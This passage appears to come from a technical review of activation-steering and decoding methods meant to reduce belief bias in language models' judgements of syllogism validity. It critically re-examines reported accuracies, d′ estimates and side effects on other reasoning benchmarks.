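No fixed α helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. Since a negative α helps on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments, Valentino and colleagues let the sign vary from one argument to the next. Their first method, an adaptation of an existing technique called CAST, checks whether the activation is more like the average for valid training arguments or the average for invalid ones. It then pushes the model towards the matching answer. Their own version, K-CAST, works in four steps:

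1. It stores the activation for each training argument, together with a label saying whether the argument is valid.
2. For a new argument, it finds the stored activations that are most similar.
3. It takes a majority vote among their labels.
4. If the vote is "valid", it subtracts the steering vector, which favours that answer. If the vote is "invalid", it adds the vector.

K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.79% to 92.60% and cut its content effect from 17.50 to 4.04. CAST raised the same model's accuracy to only 81.04%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

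A push of the same size for every argument could not have raised discrimination in this way, so the combined system is better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But the improvement may come from the classifier, whose vote labels each argument valid or invalid before the vector is added. If the push were strong enough to determine every answer, the steered model's answers would match the classifier's, and a classifier with 93% accuracy would produce a model with 93% accuracy. Valentino and colleagues do not report the vote's accuracy without the model, which is needed to settle the question.

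The steering method in *Abstract Activation Spaces* raises a similar question. The paper pairs each syllogism with a version in letters, such as "All A are B", and trains small networks called Abstractors to predict the activation on the lettered version from the activation on the original. The model processes each argument twice. The Abstractors make their predictions from the first pass, and the method blends them into several middle layers during the second.

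The paper's main score multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief agrees with logic and those where it conflicts. Steering raised this score from 58.1 to 97.0, averaged over six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike Valentino and colleagues, these researchers chose the steering strength using validation data.

With steering, all six models did 4% to 17% better on ordinary syllogisms than on abstract ones without it. Mistral-7B, for example, got about 97% of the ordinary ones right, compared with 85.3% of the abstract ones. This suggests that the Abstractors do more than strip away content, which should have made the two scores about equal.

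The extra accuracy may have come partly from the training procedure, in which the networks learned from the right answers as well as from the removal of content. When a model misjudged the abstract version of an argument, the researchers replaced it with another abstract argument of the same validity that the model had judged correctly. Training also pushed the predicted activation away from that of an argument with the opposite validity. In a further test, the researchers trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to pick between them. Accuracy reached nearly 100% in languages with plenty of training data, so the predicted activation was enough to determine the model's verdict.

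### Is validity represented in the model already?

Both methods could still be using information that the models compute by themselves, and the activations clearly contain a lot of it. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, a classifier trained on the last token's activations identified valid English arguments with about 95% accuracy, while the model's own answers were often less accurate.

The Abstractors were trained only on English, but they also worked in other languages. They raised the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. A network that had only learned which English words accompany valid arguments could not have done this, so the models must represent some aspects of an argument's form similarly across languages.

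This does not establish that the models represent validity itself. The data for the Abstractors use only 24 argument forms, and every form in the test set also appears in training. A classifier could learn which combinations of "all", "some" and "no" make a valid argument and recognise them in new words, even if the model represents only the argument's form. Testing the classifier on forms left out of its training would show whether the model also represents validity.

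A classifier may also be able to read information that has little influence on the answer, as the experiments on authority and truth showed. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) report a related result for everyday reasoning, such as judging whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. They found some neurons that responded to a problem's structure and others that responded to its specific content. They then disturbed each group and found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' humanlike pattern of answers, including the errors.

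### The directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of belief bias in the geometry of the activations. They had ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judge whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether single statements were true. For each task, they subtracted the average activation before a negative answer ("invalid" or "false") from the average before a positive one ("valid" or "true").

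The two directions were similar in the late layers, where adding or subtracting these vectors could reliably flip the model's answer. Their cosine similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models described in detail. The validity direction had cosine similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions from two other tasks: classifying requests as harmful or harmless, and deciding which of two terms is broader.

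Each vector also changed answers on the other vector's task. Adding the direction for "true" could change a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the direction for "valid" could make a model call a false statement true. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where such a vector flipped more than 75% of the answers on the other task. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, belief bias tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

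The researchers conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility, perhaps because most valid arguments in their training data also have true premises. However, they grouped the activations by the model's answers rather than the correct answers, so each direction points from one answer to the other. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, and the part the two directions share may represent little more than affirmation. The control tasks do not rule this out, since "harmless" and "broader" are less clearly affirmative. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control, because one answer is clearly affirmative but unrelated to truth.

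The steering results have the same limitation. The researchers always steered the model away from its original answer and counted how often the answer flipped. A vector that flipped every answer would fully control the model's answers without changing its ability to judge arguments. A model that was right 82% of the time would then be right 18% of the time.

### How much of the bias in models is response bias?

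Bertolazzi and colleagues report each model's accuracy on all four kinds of argument, which Valentino and colleagues do not. These figures are enough to calculate d′ separately for plausible and implausible conclusions. The table covers four models answering without written reasoning. The last column gives the difference in lean, which is how much more a model leans toward answering "valid" when the conclusion is plausible than when it is implausible.

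| Model | d′, plausible | d′, implausible | Shift towards "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.52 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.26 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.82 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.12 | 2.23 | 1.11 |

All four models lean more towards "valid" when the conclusion is plausible, as people do. But they are also worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible, as are the other six models. The older theories of human reasoning predicted that they would be better at it. Belief bias in these models therefore seems to have two parts, and an intervention that only corrects the lean towards "valid" would leave the models just as bad at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible.

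These estimates are rough because the test set has only about 384 arguments and the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width. Implausible conclusions also tend to come with false premises, such as "All canines are cats", so the models may be reacting to the premises rather than to the conclusions.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the bias in nearly all of them. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 86.5% to above 96%, and the gap between how often it labeled plausible and implausible conclusions "valid" fell from 21 points to about 2. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, step-by-step reasoning helped three older models much less, so the benefit may depend on how well a model has learned to reason in writing.

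### Removing plausibility from the judgement

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility by steering. They computed a model's average activation while it judged validity and subtracted its average activation while it judged truth. They then added 1.5 times this difference to its activations while it judged syllogisms. The vector is the same for every argument and contains no information about which ones are valid.

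In Qwen2.5-32B, the difference in acceptance between plausible and implausible conclusions fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, while accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. A uniform shift towards one answer can't explain this, because given the model's original acceptance rates, a shift large enough to bring the difference down to 7 points would have cut accuracy to about 54%. The vector must have changed how much plausibility affected the answers, so this is the clearest case of steering that reduced belief bias itself.

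It is less clear that the model became a better judge of arguments. If it had kept its original discrimination and lost all its response bias, accuracy should have reached about 90%. Accuracy stayed at 82%, so the vector probably either weakened discrimination or introduced a new preference for one answer across all arguments. The belief-bias score would not reflect such a preference, because it only compares plausible conclusions with implausible ones.

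The reported result for Qwen3-14B is much better, with accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70% and the difference falling from 21.3 points to 4.3. But the paper also reports 96.70% accuracy for the same model with step-by-step reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

The researchers picked the strength of the vector by trying five values on these two models. For each model, they picked the layer that reduced the bias most without lowering accuracy by more than 5%. They do not mention using separate data for these choices. Because the larger model has more than 60 layers to choose from and the test set is small, the results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

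### Other kinds of reasoning

If steering made models better at judging arguments, it should also improve their performance on other logical tasks. Valentino and colleagues tested their steering vectors on ProntoQA, which requires deduction from several premises, and Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can detect when a formally correct inference conflicts with its factual knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after steering.

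| Model | ProntoQA (%) | Rulebreakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 → 53.6 | 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 → 52.2 | 92.0 → 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 → 56.4 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

The reported gains of 8.1% and 5.2% on ProntoQA are relative, and correspond to increases of 4.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Both models remained close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two possible answers. Gemma, the only model clearly above chance before the intervention, lost nearly all of that advantage.

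A drop on Rulebreakers is harder to interpret because the task rewards a model for letting its knowledge override a formal rule, which an intervention against belief bias is meant to prevent. Gemma's loss of 6.4 points could mean that steering worked as intended or that it did general damage. The drop on ProntoQA and an 8.6% rise in the perplexity of Gemma's English text make damage more likely. Perplexity rose by only 2.0% in Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

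The Abstractors similarly lowered accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, with larger drops on factual subjects such as geography and biology than on formal logic and abstract algebra. At the strengths that worked best on syllogisms, perplexity rose by no more than about 5%. Anyone using such a method would want to switch it off for questions that depend on knowledge, which requires identifying those questions in advance.

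### Contrastive decoding and attention heads

No published study seems to have tested context-aware decoding (CAD) or scaling attention heads on judgements of validity. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) used the older method of contrasting a strong model with a weak one, and covered reasoning in general rather than syllogisms.

The closest work on attention heads is by Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They had GPT-2 Medium complete syllogisms such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", and compared the logits of "mortal" and "humans". Using versions with letters in place of the words, they found a set of attention heads that was necessary and sufficient for the task. Early layers favoured repeating the first premise, which would give "humans". Head 11.10, in the middle of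 the network, then suppressed the repeated word, and later heads promoted the correct one.

The same heads were still necessary when the syllogisms contained real words, including false premises such as "All people are blond". But with real words, other heads that carry general knowledge also influenced the answer, which Kim and colleagues see as a possible source of belief bias. They removed heads to find out which ones mattered, but did not try scaling them to improve the model's reasoning.

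To reason correctly in this task, a model has to avoid simply copying from the prompt. An intervention that strengthened copying might make GPT-2 repeat "humans" more often, even though it would appear to improve answers to questions about the capital of Poland. The task also contains only valid arguments, so a model could get every item right without being able to recognise an invalid one.

A believable but invalid argument is even less like the conflicts these methods were built for. In the argument about roses, nothing in the prompt contradicts the model's memory, so a model that follows the premises perfectly has no reason to change its answer. To reject the argument, it has to notice a possibility that the premises allow but do not mention. A higher context-following rate therefore does not predict how a model will judge such an argument.

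CAD might nonetheless reduce belief bias by a different route. Suppose the run without context leaves out the premises but keeps the conclusion and the question of whether it is valid. The model can then go only by how believable the conclusion is, and CAD subtracts this from its judgement of the full argument. With invented numbers and α = 1:

| Argument | Lead of "valid" with premises | Without premises | Under CAD |
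|---|---|---|---|
| Roses (invalid, believable) | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Whales (valid, unbelievable) | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

CAD would correct both answers here. But a model might equally answer "invalid" whenever the premises are missing, because nothing supports the conclusion. If the lead without premises were −2.0 for the roses argument too, CAD would raise the lead of "valid" from 0.8 to 3.6 and make the error worse. CAD would then push the model towards "valid" on almost every argument, which would change its response bias but not its discrimination.
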